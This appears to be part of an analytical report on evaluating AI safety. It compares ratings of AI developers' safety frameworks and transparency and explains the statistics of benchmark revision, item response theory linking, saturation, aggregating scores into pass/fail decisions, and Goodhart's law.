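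Grades based on safety documents overrate companies that promise more than they do. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. Its draft framework also included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted them. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking skill. A grader scoring the final text can penalize xAI for the missing thresholds but not for the missing model card.

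G42's third place has a different problem. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write G42's framework. This matters even if the scorers did not favour G42, because a company that gets advice from an organization will probably produce a document that matches that organization's idea of a good framework. G42's score may therefore show mainly that it took the advice. Rescoring by someone with no connection to either organization would reveal any favouritism, but a framework written to suit the criteria would still do well even if the criteria were wrong.

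### A rubric with broader questions

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed asking more directly whether a framework would work. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible |
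| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The rubric breaks these into 21 indicators. One indicator is whether clear causal pathways link the company's thresholds, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. A framework could do well on SaferAI's criteria and badly on this indicator if it lists many safeguards without explaining why they would be enough. The credibility criterion isn't tied to current best practice. Alaga and colleagues say the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify its safety.

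Broader questions are harder to answer consistently. An A means that only marginal improvements remain and that the company's effort is clearly commensurate with the stakes, but experts disagree about the stakes. Alaga and colleagues admit that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart and that treating all seven criteria as equally important is unrealistic. The example grades in their paper are for five unnamed sample frameworks, and they did not grade any real company.

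Stelling and colleagues expect that frameworks scoring highly on their 65 criteria would also do well on such rubrics. A second team could test this claim about convergent evidence by grading the same 12 frameworks with the seven-criterion rubric. If the rankings differed greatly, the detailed checklist would be missing much of what makes a framework credible.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, outside experts send in their grades. In a Delphi study, they also meet to discuss their reasons and can then change their grades. In an audit, a third party sees confidential information and talks to key staff, so this method is best suited to judging whether a company will comply.

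### What internal access adds

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has had this kind of access at Anthropic and used it to review a risk report. Unlike a framework, a risk report describes the risks of a company's actual models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that AI will dramatically speed up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for this danger. The company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

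The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted at the time that Anthropic was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

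In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Someone grading the public text might well have given it good marks, because it set a clear threshold and clearly stated that Anthropic had not reached it, but the text didn't reveal how close the estimate was to that threshold.

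METR's access also had limits. Between August 12 and October 29, it saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers, but did not try the unreleased models itself. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they cannot check.

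Terms of access differ even between reviews of the same document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. An "external review" can therefore be based on one internal document or on months of interviews and data.

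An earlier METR review shows why a document's quality and its conclusion should be judged separately. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate because, among other problems, it relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. The report could fairly have received a poor grade, but it would have been wrong to infer from that grade that the risk was high.

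### How far three raters agree

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much developers disclose. Five companies appear in it as well as in SaferAI's study and the AI Safety Index, and the table shows how the three raters rank them.

| Company | SaferAI (2025) | AI Safety Index (2026) | Transparency Index (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
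| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Transparency Index's summary puts Meta and OpenAI in the last two places among six long-standing participants, but its wording leaves their order unclear, so the calculations here cover both possibilities. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here, d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. With five companies, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index differ only in swapping Meta and Google, so each of these has a d of 1 and the correlation is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. The other two comparisons give:

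- 0.90 between the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index if OpenAI discloses more than Meta, or 0.70 if Meta discloses more.
- 0.70 between SaferAI and the Transparency Index if OpenAI discloses more, or 0.60 if Meta does.

These high correlations are very weak evidence of agreement because they cover only five companies. Two random rankings of five companies would correlate at 0.90 or more about 4% of the time, at 0.70 or more about 12%, and at 0.60 or more about 18%. Much of the agreement also comes from every ranking placing Anthropic first and xAI last. Among the other three, SaferAI ranks OpenAI first, then Meta, then Google, while the Transparency Index puts Google first.

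The agreement between ratings also depends on their dates. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, while the AI Safety Index used evidence up to June 2026. The Index's previous edition, from December 2025, ranked xAI above Meta. Using that edition lowers the correlation with SaferAI from 0.90 to 0.70, so one update to one rating changes the correlation as much as switching raters might.

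The raters are not fully independent either. The four indicators in the AI Safety Index's Safety Frameworks domain have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, so the two raters may agree because they overlook the same things.

### The dispute over Meta and Google DeepMind

A fourth rater, AI Lab Watch, also puts Google above Meta, by a much wider margin. According to Stelling and colleagues, it gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also consider evidence beyond the framework, such as safety research.

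This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because the AI Safety Index rates Google above Meta on frameworks alone, with the Future of Life Institute's reviewers giving Google a C and Meta a C-. The gap is small, and the reviewers had later evidence, but they also seem to have judged similar material differently.

The grades also show that a score means little without its scale. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, which would be a failing grade in most schools, while the institute's panel gave the company's frameworks a B-.

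### Scope, measurement and weight

Researchers have studied the same problem with far more data in ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters for investors. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six major raters' scores for 924 companies in *Aggregate Confusion*. Correlations between raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. Credit ratings, by comparison, correlate at 0.99. Credit raters have a fairly clear target, the probability that a borrower will default, whereas ESG raters, like AI safety raters, first have to decide what good performance means.

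Berg and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement. Scope divergence arises when one rater includes an attribute, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. Measurement divergence arises when raters assess the same attribute with different indicators. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Weight divergence arises when raters disagree about how much each attribute should count.

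To measure these, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each rater's published scores from its category scores, and worked out how much each source contributed to the divergence. Measurement accounted for 56%, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

All three sources appear in the AI ratings. The clearest difference in scope is that SaferAI considers only frameworks, while the AI Safety Index also covers subjects such as whistleblowing, military use and harm to users. The Transparency Index asks about training data, which has little to do with whether a company could contain a dangerous model.

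SaferAI and the AI Safety Index measure testing for dangerous capabilities differently. SaferAI gives credit for what a company commits to, whereas the Index's Risk Assessment domain looks at assessments the company has carried out. SaferAI gave Meta 27% for risk analysis, almost the highest of its 12 scores, and Google 21%. In the Index's domain, Meta got a D+ and Google a C+. The two categories don't match exactly, but the reversal is what one would expect if Meta's written plans are better than its published testing.

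The weight given to each dimension can also determine how companies rank. In SaferAI's study, Google scores higher than Meta only on risk treatment. If that dimension counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the others split the rest equally, Google would rank above Meta.

The ESG percentages shouldn't be applied to AI, where scope probably matters more because the raters set out to measure different things. The split between scope and measurement also depends on how broadly one defines the categories. Berg and colleagues point out that if only identical indicators counted as the same attribute, all of the ESG disagreement would be about scope. Similarly, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index disagree about measurement if a promise to run a test and a completed test count as the same attribute, and about scope if they don't.

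In the ESG data, giving every rater the same weights would have removed little of the disagreement. People who dislike a rating often propose new weights because these are easy to change. If the same is true of AI ratings as of the ESG data, raters would do better to compare their evidence for the same company and practice.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. Even after they accounted for the company and the category, a rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. SaferAI may have the same problem because one researcher gave the initial scores in three of the four dimensions. A simple test would be to assign each dimension to a different person and check whether the correlations between dimensions fall.

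Requiring all raters to use one method would make their ratings more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. In a later article on ESG ratings, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardization because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research on better ones. They also find that the ratings, though noisy, contain some signal, especially about stock returns. AI safety raters don't yet have a comparable outcome to check their scores against. A record of which companies later kept their written commitments would be a good start, and the quotations SaferAI has published already include many of the commitments to check.

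## Revising a test or index and comparing scores over time

Raters repeat their assessments every year or so, and readers compare the new scores with the old ones. A test or index that never changes makes this easy, but it goes out of date as developers train their models on its items, companies adopt practices that its indicators don't cover, and scores bunch near the top. If its makers revise it, a change in the score may come from the revision rather than from a change in the models or companies.

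Indexes in other fields are also revised. The United Nations changed its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by health, education and income, several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because academics criticized it. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, point out that these changes complicate comparisons over time but that the Human Development Index is still among the most trusted indexes of its kind.

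### An average that went from 37 to 58 to 41

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI developers one point for each of 100 indicators on which they disclose enough about their main model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the announcement of the latest edition, mentions that the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding as "foundation model transparency declined in 2025", in a sentence that omits the new criteria.

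Much of the earlier rise came from a change in method. In 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what ten developers had already published. In 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which could include information that wasn't yet public. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that this new information added 14.2 points to the average score of 58, which would otherwise have been about 44. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 even though both scores were for the same model, Jurassic-2. OpenAI was also scored on the same model both times and gained one point.

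The disclosures gave the public new information, such as the 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted in training Writer's model. But a company's score now depended partly on its willingness to fill in a long form. Companies also earned some points by reporting that they had nothing to disclose. Scores on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the companies said that they used no outside workers to produce training data.

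The 2023 scores were probably a little too low as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the researchers tried an AI agent on six companies in 2025, it found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company. Not all of this information would have changed a score, but the 2023 team had no such tool and must have missed some disclosures.

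### What the 2025 fall can show

The 2025 edition changed the indicators, the companies and, for some companies, who wrote the report. Recalculating the average for groups of companies that stayed the same is one way to separate the effects of these changes. The last three rows of this table come from the published scores of individual companies.

| Companies included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
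| All those scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Six scored in every edition | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Nine scored in 2024 and 2025 | | 55 | 49 |
| Seven that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | | 56 | 54 |

The average score fell by 17 points between the last two editions, but by only 6 points among the nine companies included in both. The other 11 points come from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 63, and the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22.

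The newcomers' low scores don't show they became less transparent in 2025. In 2024, the index scored only developers that agreed to write a report, which excluded xAI and four others that the researchers had approached. In 2025, the researchers wrote reports themselves for six companies that didn't submit one. Those six averaged 25, and the seven that wrote their own averaged 54. Under the 2024 rule, the headline figure for 2025 would have been 54, a fall of 4 points from 2024.

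Wan and colleagues say that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in". After the initial scoring, companies could respond with corrections and further disclosures, which raised the average by 9.7 points, more than the 6-point fall among the nine repeat companies. But effort doesn't explain the whole gap between the two kinds of report. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as whether the model's weights are available, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, so the others seem to disclose somewhat less in general.

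The last row of the table leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, although declining to write a report is arguably a loss of transparency in itself. Anthropic still discussed its scores with the researchers at length, so it may not have put in less effort overall. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The averages also hide very different changes among companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

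None of these comparisons accounts for the change in indicators. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 are altered, split or merged versions of old ones and 55 are new. Many are harder to meet. A company could previously earn a point for listing vague capabilities such as "text generation", but now has to say which capabilities it specifically trained the model for. The average score on capabilities fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, though 12 of the 13 companies still published capability tests. Other indicators became easier. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can earn a point by explaining that another firm holds the information. The changes probably made the index harder overall, but nobody has measured by how much.

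The nine unchanged indicators allow a fairer comparison, with 81 company-indicator pairs. Counting the points gained and lost on those pairs would be useful, but the result couldn't represent the whole index. An indicator left unchanged by such a thorough revision was probably clear and still relevant, so these nine may not be typical of the hundred.

The best evidence of decline is in what the companies disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, OpenAI named its computing provider and Meta said how many chips it had used, but none of them did so in 2025. OpenAI had also described in some detail how it enforced its usage policy for GPT-4, but said far less for o3, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. These examples don't depend on the scoring method, but they are hand-picked, and some reflect a change of model. Mistral, for example, lost the point for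 open weights because its main model in 2024 was open and its main model in 2025 was closed.

Disclosure also improved in some areas. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would guard against such theft found that 11 had published nothing about their safeguards by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues credit their own index for some of the new disclosures.

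The evidence supports the conclusion that several leading companies, particularly Meta and OpenAI, disclosed less about their 2025 models, and that fewer companies cooperated with the index. It doesn't show that the industry became 17 points less transparent, or that it was 4 points more transparent than in 2023. Changes in rank are somewhat safer to interpret because a uniformly harder test wouldn't change the order, although new indicators that cover different subjects still could. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to fifth. Anthropic rose from fourth to second, even though it was the only one of the six that didn't write its own report in 2025.

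### Linking two versions

Test makers in education handle revisions with a standard method called linking. They keep some items in both versions and use those items to put the two sets of scores on a common scale.

Suppose that a refusal test has 100 equally hard items, and that a group of similar models passes 75% of them. The test's makers keep 20 items and replace the other 80 with harder ones. A year later, the models behave exactly as before. They still pass 75% of the shared items, but only 50% of the new ones, so their score is:

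0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%

Comparing only the shared items shows no change in safety, even though the headline score fell by 20 points. For many purposes, that comparison is enough. To count the results from the new items too, evaluators can use linking, which estimates how much harder those items are.

Item response theory estimates item difficulty and model level together. If all items discriminate equally, the log-odds of a pass equal the model's level minus the item's difficulty. A 75% chance of passing corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10, and a 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0.

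1. Estimate the old version's scale. It has no natural zero, so put zero at the average difficulty of the items. The shared items then have a difficulty of 0, and the models have a level of 1.10.
2. Estimate the new version's scale separately, again with zero at the average difficulty. The new items are 1.10 harder than the shared ones and make up 80% of the test, so the average is now 0.88 above the shared items. On this scale, the shared items have a difficulty of −0.88 and the models have a level of 0.22.
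3. Compare the shared items. Their wording hasn't changed, so the difference between 0 and −0.88 must come from the new position of zero. Add 0.88 to every estimate from the new version.
4. Read off the results. The models' level is 0.22 + 0.88 = 1.10, as it was the year before, and the new items have a difficulty of 1.10.

If items also differ in discrimination, the two scales can have different units as well as different zero points, so linking has to correct for both.

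This comparison assumes that the shared items work the same way in both years. If developers had trained on those 20 items and their models now passed 95% of them, the calculation would show a large rise in safety, from 1.10 to 2.94, and would make the new items look harder than they are. If only a few shared items have leaked, the test's makers can identify them because their difficulty has fallen more than that of the others, and drop them. The makers can't tell from the scores if every shared item has leaked, which is a good reason to keep these items secret. The judge also has to stay the same, or the makers have to rate a set of stored answers with both the old judge and the new one.

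Twenty shared items are also rather few, since a single model's pass rate on them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The link is therefore reliable only with a fair number of models. The transparency index has nine shared indicators and nine repeat companies, which is too little overlap for linking to work well. Its researchers could instead score some companies on both the old and new indicators in the same year. This would take more work but directly show how much of the fall came from the revision.

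### Saturation and its remedies

Saturation is the most common reason to revise a benchmark, but it is far from universal. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) examined six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, and 19 did on HarmBench. No model scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or the biology part of WMDP.

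One remedy for a saturated test is to replace the easy items with harder ones. This works best if the makers don't wait too long, because an item that every model passes in both years can't help link the two years' scores. A saturated test can still be worth running as a minimum check. If a new model fails prompts that every other model has handled safely for two years, its developer should investigate.

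Another remedy is to get more information from the existing items. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted an item response model to the red-teaming results and found that the 67 top models, which had almost the same raw scores, had estimated levels ranging from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by nearly five units in estimated level.

Much of that distance comes from the choice of scale. The log-odds of 0.957 and 0.999 are about 3.1 and 6.9, so converting the raw scores alone puts the two models 3.8 units apart. The conversion adds no new evidence, and the estimated levels ranked models in almost the same order as the raw scores on every benchmark (a correlation of at least 0.97).

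The two models still differ by far more than chance would explain. One failed 43 of 1,000 prompts and the other failed one. At those rates, a service that received a million such prompts a day would get about 43,000 unsafe answers from the first model and about 1,000 from the second. That difference could easily matter more to a developer choosing between them than a gap between 0.60 and 0.64 on a harder test.

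Whether the result matters for safety depends on what the 43 failures are. They could be instructions for making a weapon, mild insults, or mistakes by a judge that wrongly penalizes one model's habit of discussing a topic while declining to help. Reading the 43 answers would take an afternoon and settle this better than any statistical model. It's harder to know whether the result extends to current attacks, since the people who wrote these prompts were trying to break the much weaker models of 2022.

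The stretched scale can also exaggerate trivial differences. Models that score 0.997 and 0.999 differ by two failures in 1,000, which could easily be luck, but their log-odds differ by 1.1. The information that an item provides about a model's level is:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here, a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for a model with a 50% chance and about 0.001 for a model with a 99.9% chance, so the item provides about 1/250 as much information about the second model. Estimated levels at the top of a saturated test are therefore very uncertain, and anyone who publishes them should include their uncertainty intervals.

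### Adaptive testing

In adaptive testing, a program chooses the items that are most informative about each model. It starts with a guess at the model's level, gives the model the item with the highest I at that level, records whether the model passes, and uses the result to update the guess and pick the next item.

Choosing test items adaptively can save a great deal of money. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, Spagliardi and colleagues found that six adaptively chosen items ranked ten held-out models almost as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. With 38 items, the difference had nearly disappeared (0.94 for adaptive items and 0.93 for random ones). Random items did as well as adaptive ones on HarmBench, and better on SafetyBench once the sample was large. On several benchmarks, fixed subsets of well-chosen items did nearly as well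 as adaptive ones, with the advantage that every model answers the same questions.

Adaptive testing only partly solves saturation. It can skip items that a strong model is sure to pass, but it can't supply hard items that the pool doesn't contain. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the estimated item difficulties describe how one set of models behaved and aren't fixed properties of the items, so the test's makers have to re-estimate them as new kinds of model arrive.

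AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and a six-item test can cover at most six of them. Its ranking may be right on average, but the test may still fail to detect a model that refuses everything except requests about one subject, such as poisons. I would use a short adaptive test to track successive versions of a model during training, but not as the last check before release.

### Changing the reviewers or the evidence

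Developer ratings can change in ways that have no close equivalent in a benchmark. The AI Safety Index covered seven companies in summer 2025, eight that December and nine in 2026, when it also added an indicator on military use. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ in both summer 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't show that its practices stayed the same, because the reviewers answered somewhat different questions.

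A change of reviewers could matter more than a change of indicators. Suppose all seven reviewers graded every domain, and the institute replaced one of them with someone who gave each grade a third of a letter lower. Every company's score would fall by about 0.3/7, or 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 points that lost OpenAI its C+. Reviewers who serve on consecutive panels can link the two sets of scores, much as shared items link two versions of a test. If the institute reported how those reviewers' grades alone had changed, readers could rule out harsher new reviewers as the explanation for lower scores, but not the possibility that returning reviewers had become stricter.

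Changes in survey participation also make scores harder to compare over time. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the December 2025 edition, reports that the top performers were widening the gap and that five companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. Some of the wider gap may therefore come from the survey answers rather than better practices.

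SaferAI changed what it was measuring when it narrowed its ratings to safety frameworks alone, so a company's rating could fall without any change in its practices. Linking can't make the old and new ratings comparable, because it assumes that both versions measure the same attribute, and a company's practices and its written commitments are different attributes. But SaferAI, unlike most test makers, can rescore old material, because the documents don't change. It could score the 2024 frameworks on its current 65 criteria and get a consistent trend without needing anything from the companies.

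### Grades that move with a reference model

AILuminate, a chatbot safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses version numbers to distinguish its editions. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) reports that version 0.5 defined 13 categories of hazard but had tests for only seven. Version 1.1 tests 12 categories, still with a single prompt and a single answer, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that the benchmark's focus will expand. Results from version 0.5 can't be compared with results from version 1.1, and the different version numbers at least help readers avoid doing so.

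The grades raise a subtler problem because most of them are relative. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that version 1.0 compares a system's rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. A system gets "Good" for a rate between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Very Good" for a rate below half. Only the top grade has a fixed standard, which is unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the reference models as the best openly available ones with up to 15 billion parameters.

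Suppose the reference system and a chatbot both give unsafe answers 2% of the time, and the chatbot is graded "Good". If a later version of the test used a reference system with a 1% rate, the same chatbot would have twice the reference rate and would drop a grade without having changed. A chatbot that halved its own rate over the same period would stay at "Good", so its grade would not show the improvement. Relative grading is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know whether a product is competitive today, but it is no use for tracking safety over time. For that, readers need the raw rate of unsafe answers and the name of the reference system.

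According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run a practice AILuminate test with about half of the prompts, drawn at random, while the official test uses the complete secret set. Because the draw is random, a system should do about equally well on both halves. If it does much better on the practice half, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts. The hidden half is also a good source of shared items for the next version, as long as developers that have taken the official test haven't saved the prompts from their logs.

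### Records to keep when revising

Uncertainty about the transparency index could have been much greater, but its researchers published a good deal about what they changed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) provides each company's report and identifies whether the company or the research team wrote it. Nobody could have calculated the last row of the earlier table without this information.

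Anyone who revises a test or rating should keep at least the following, and publish whatever doesn't reveal secret items:

- The complete old version, with its scoring rules, and a list showing which items the makers kept, reworded, split, merged or dropped.
- Results for each item and each model or company, since an average can't be recalculated for a different group without them.
- The reason each company joined or left, who supplied the evidence about it, and how much its score changed after it responded.
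- The stored answers of tested models and the exact version of the judge, so that a later judge can rate the same answers.
- Scores for some models or companies on both versions, from the same period.
- For relative grades, the reference system and its raw results. For panels, which reviewers continued from the previous edition.

The makers should also write down why they are changing each item before they see how the change affects the scores. This matters most when a developer revises its own safety test. If it drops 30 items as "unrepresentative" after its new model has failed them, outsiders will have no way to tell whether the items were really bad.

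## Using one score to decide whether a model or developer is safe

People who buy, release or regulate a model have to make a yes-or-no decision based on its scores. The easiest way is to compare an average with a cutoff, but an average can hide a single result that should determine the decision.

### What an average hides

Suppose a safety test has five components, each covering one kind of harm. Model A scores 0.99 on four of them and 0.40 on the fifth, while model B scores 0.87 on all five:

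- A's average is (4 × 0.99 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.872.
- B's average is 0.870.

A ranks slightly higher. With 1,000 requests per component, A gives 640 unsafe answers and B gives 650, but 600 of A's unsafe answers involve a single kind of harm.

Which model is safer depends on how common and how damaging that harm is. If only 1% of a service's requests fall under the fifth component, A fails 1.6% of all requests and B fails 13%. But if a failure on that component does 100 times as much damage as any other, A does more than twice as much expected damage as B. Ranking the models by their plain averages makes sense only if all five kinds of request are about equally common and equally harmful.

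Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's rate of unsafe answers to each kind of request by that kind's share of real traffic. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table below applies their formula to their figures.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unsafe answers per million requests |
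|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The paper's table gives about 11,500 unsafe answers for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. These figures don't follow from the formula, and they reverse the order it gives for the two categories. With either set of figures, refusal rates that look fairly similar lead to very different numbers of unsafe answers.

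The correction assumes that the test prompts in each category are about as hard to refuse as the real ones. It also leaves out severity. One bad answer to someone considering suicide may matter more than thousands of explicit stories, so a developer shouldn't set priorities from these counts alone.

### Requiring a minimum on every component

A buyer could instead reject any model that scores below 0.85 on any component, in which case B passes and A fails. The main advantage of this rule is that good results on some components can't make up for a dangerous result on another.

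The rule is more sensitive to noise than an average. Suppose B's true pass rate is 0.87 on every component and each component has 200 items. B has a 17% chance of scoring below 0.85 on any given component and a 61% chance of doing so on at least one, so the rule would usually reject B even though it deserves to pass. Increasing the number of items tenfold, to 2,000 per component, would lower the chance of wrongly rejecting B to about 2%.

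One faulty measurement can also determine the result. The AI Safety Index's evidence includes a score of 0.00 for Google's model on a social bias test. The score is probably due to a failed run, but a minimum-score rule would have rejected the model because of it.

Minimum rules also discard a lot of information. If the AI Safety Index graded each company by its worst domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Those grades may fairly summarize the companies' readiness for very advanced AI, but they don't help anyone choose between Meta and Mistral. Minimum rules also give developers no reason to improve a model further once it clears every minimum.

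A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is a compromise that gives A 0.83 and B 0.87. The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a country's high income would compensate less for low life expectancy. But A's 0.83 still looks respectable, even though the model fails most requests of one kind.

Most buyers would do better to set minimums only for the few harms they could not tolerate, test for those harms with large samples, and average the scores for the rest. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, similarly requires a car to reach a minimum score in every area to earn a given number of stars. Whoever sets a minimum still has to justify it, and 0.85 has no special significance.

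### Severe failures that a test never finds

For the worst harms, even a perfect score may not be enough. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 trials without a failure. If it fails each request independently with probability p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A result of no failures in 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

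The bound holds only under fairly strict conditions:

- The trials have to be independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 20 rewordings each of 50 requests, and the model treats all rewordings alike, the test amounts to 50 trials and the bound rises to about 6%.
- The judge has to notice failures. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%.
- The prompts have to resemble real requests. If 1% of real requests are in a language that the test left out, the model could fail all of them, and the bound rises to about 13,000 failures per million.

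The third condition is the hardest to meet. Attackers look for prompts on which a model fails, so its failure rate on randomly chosen prompts is a poor predictor of what a determined attacker will find.

Developers can sometimes support a claim about very rare failures by testing safeguards separately. Suppose the model answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, only one request in a million gets through, and testers can check each rate with several thousand trials. But they probably don't fail independently, because a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. If the filter misses a fifth of the answers to prompts that get past the model, the combined rate is one in 5,000. Testers should therefore measure the filter's miss rate on the answers to those prompts.

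### What happens when the score becomes a target

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to raise the score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. The usual, broader version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that using an indicator to make decisions also distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. A safety team under pressure to raise a refusal score may spend months on familiar prompts and neglect risks that no benchmark covers.

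Ulurmak and Kurban draw on a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates four mechanisms. Each has a plausible counterpart in safety testing:

- Regressional: a top score is partly luck. If a test's reliability is 0.6, a model that scores ten points above average should score only about six above on a repeat.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at the extremes. A somewhat higher refusal rate may indicate a safer model, but a model that refuses everything is useless.
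- Causal: raising the score does not change the thing it used to accompany, as when a developer trains on the test prompts.
- Adversarial: somebody exploits the measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn against inferring a mechanism from its symptoms alone. A gap between test scores and later behaviour could come from any of the four mechanisms, and the remedies differ. For example, repeating the test helps with luck but not with cheating.

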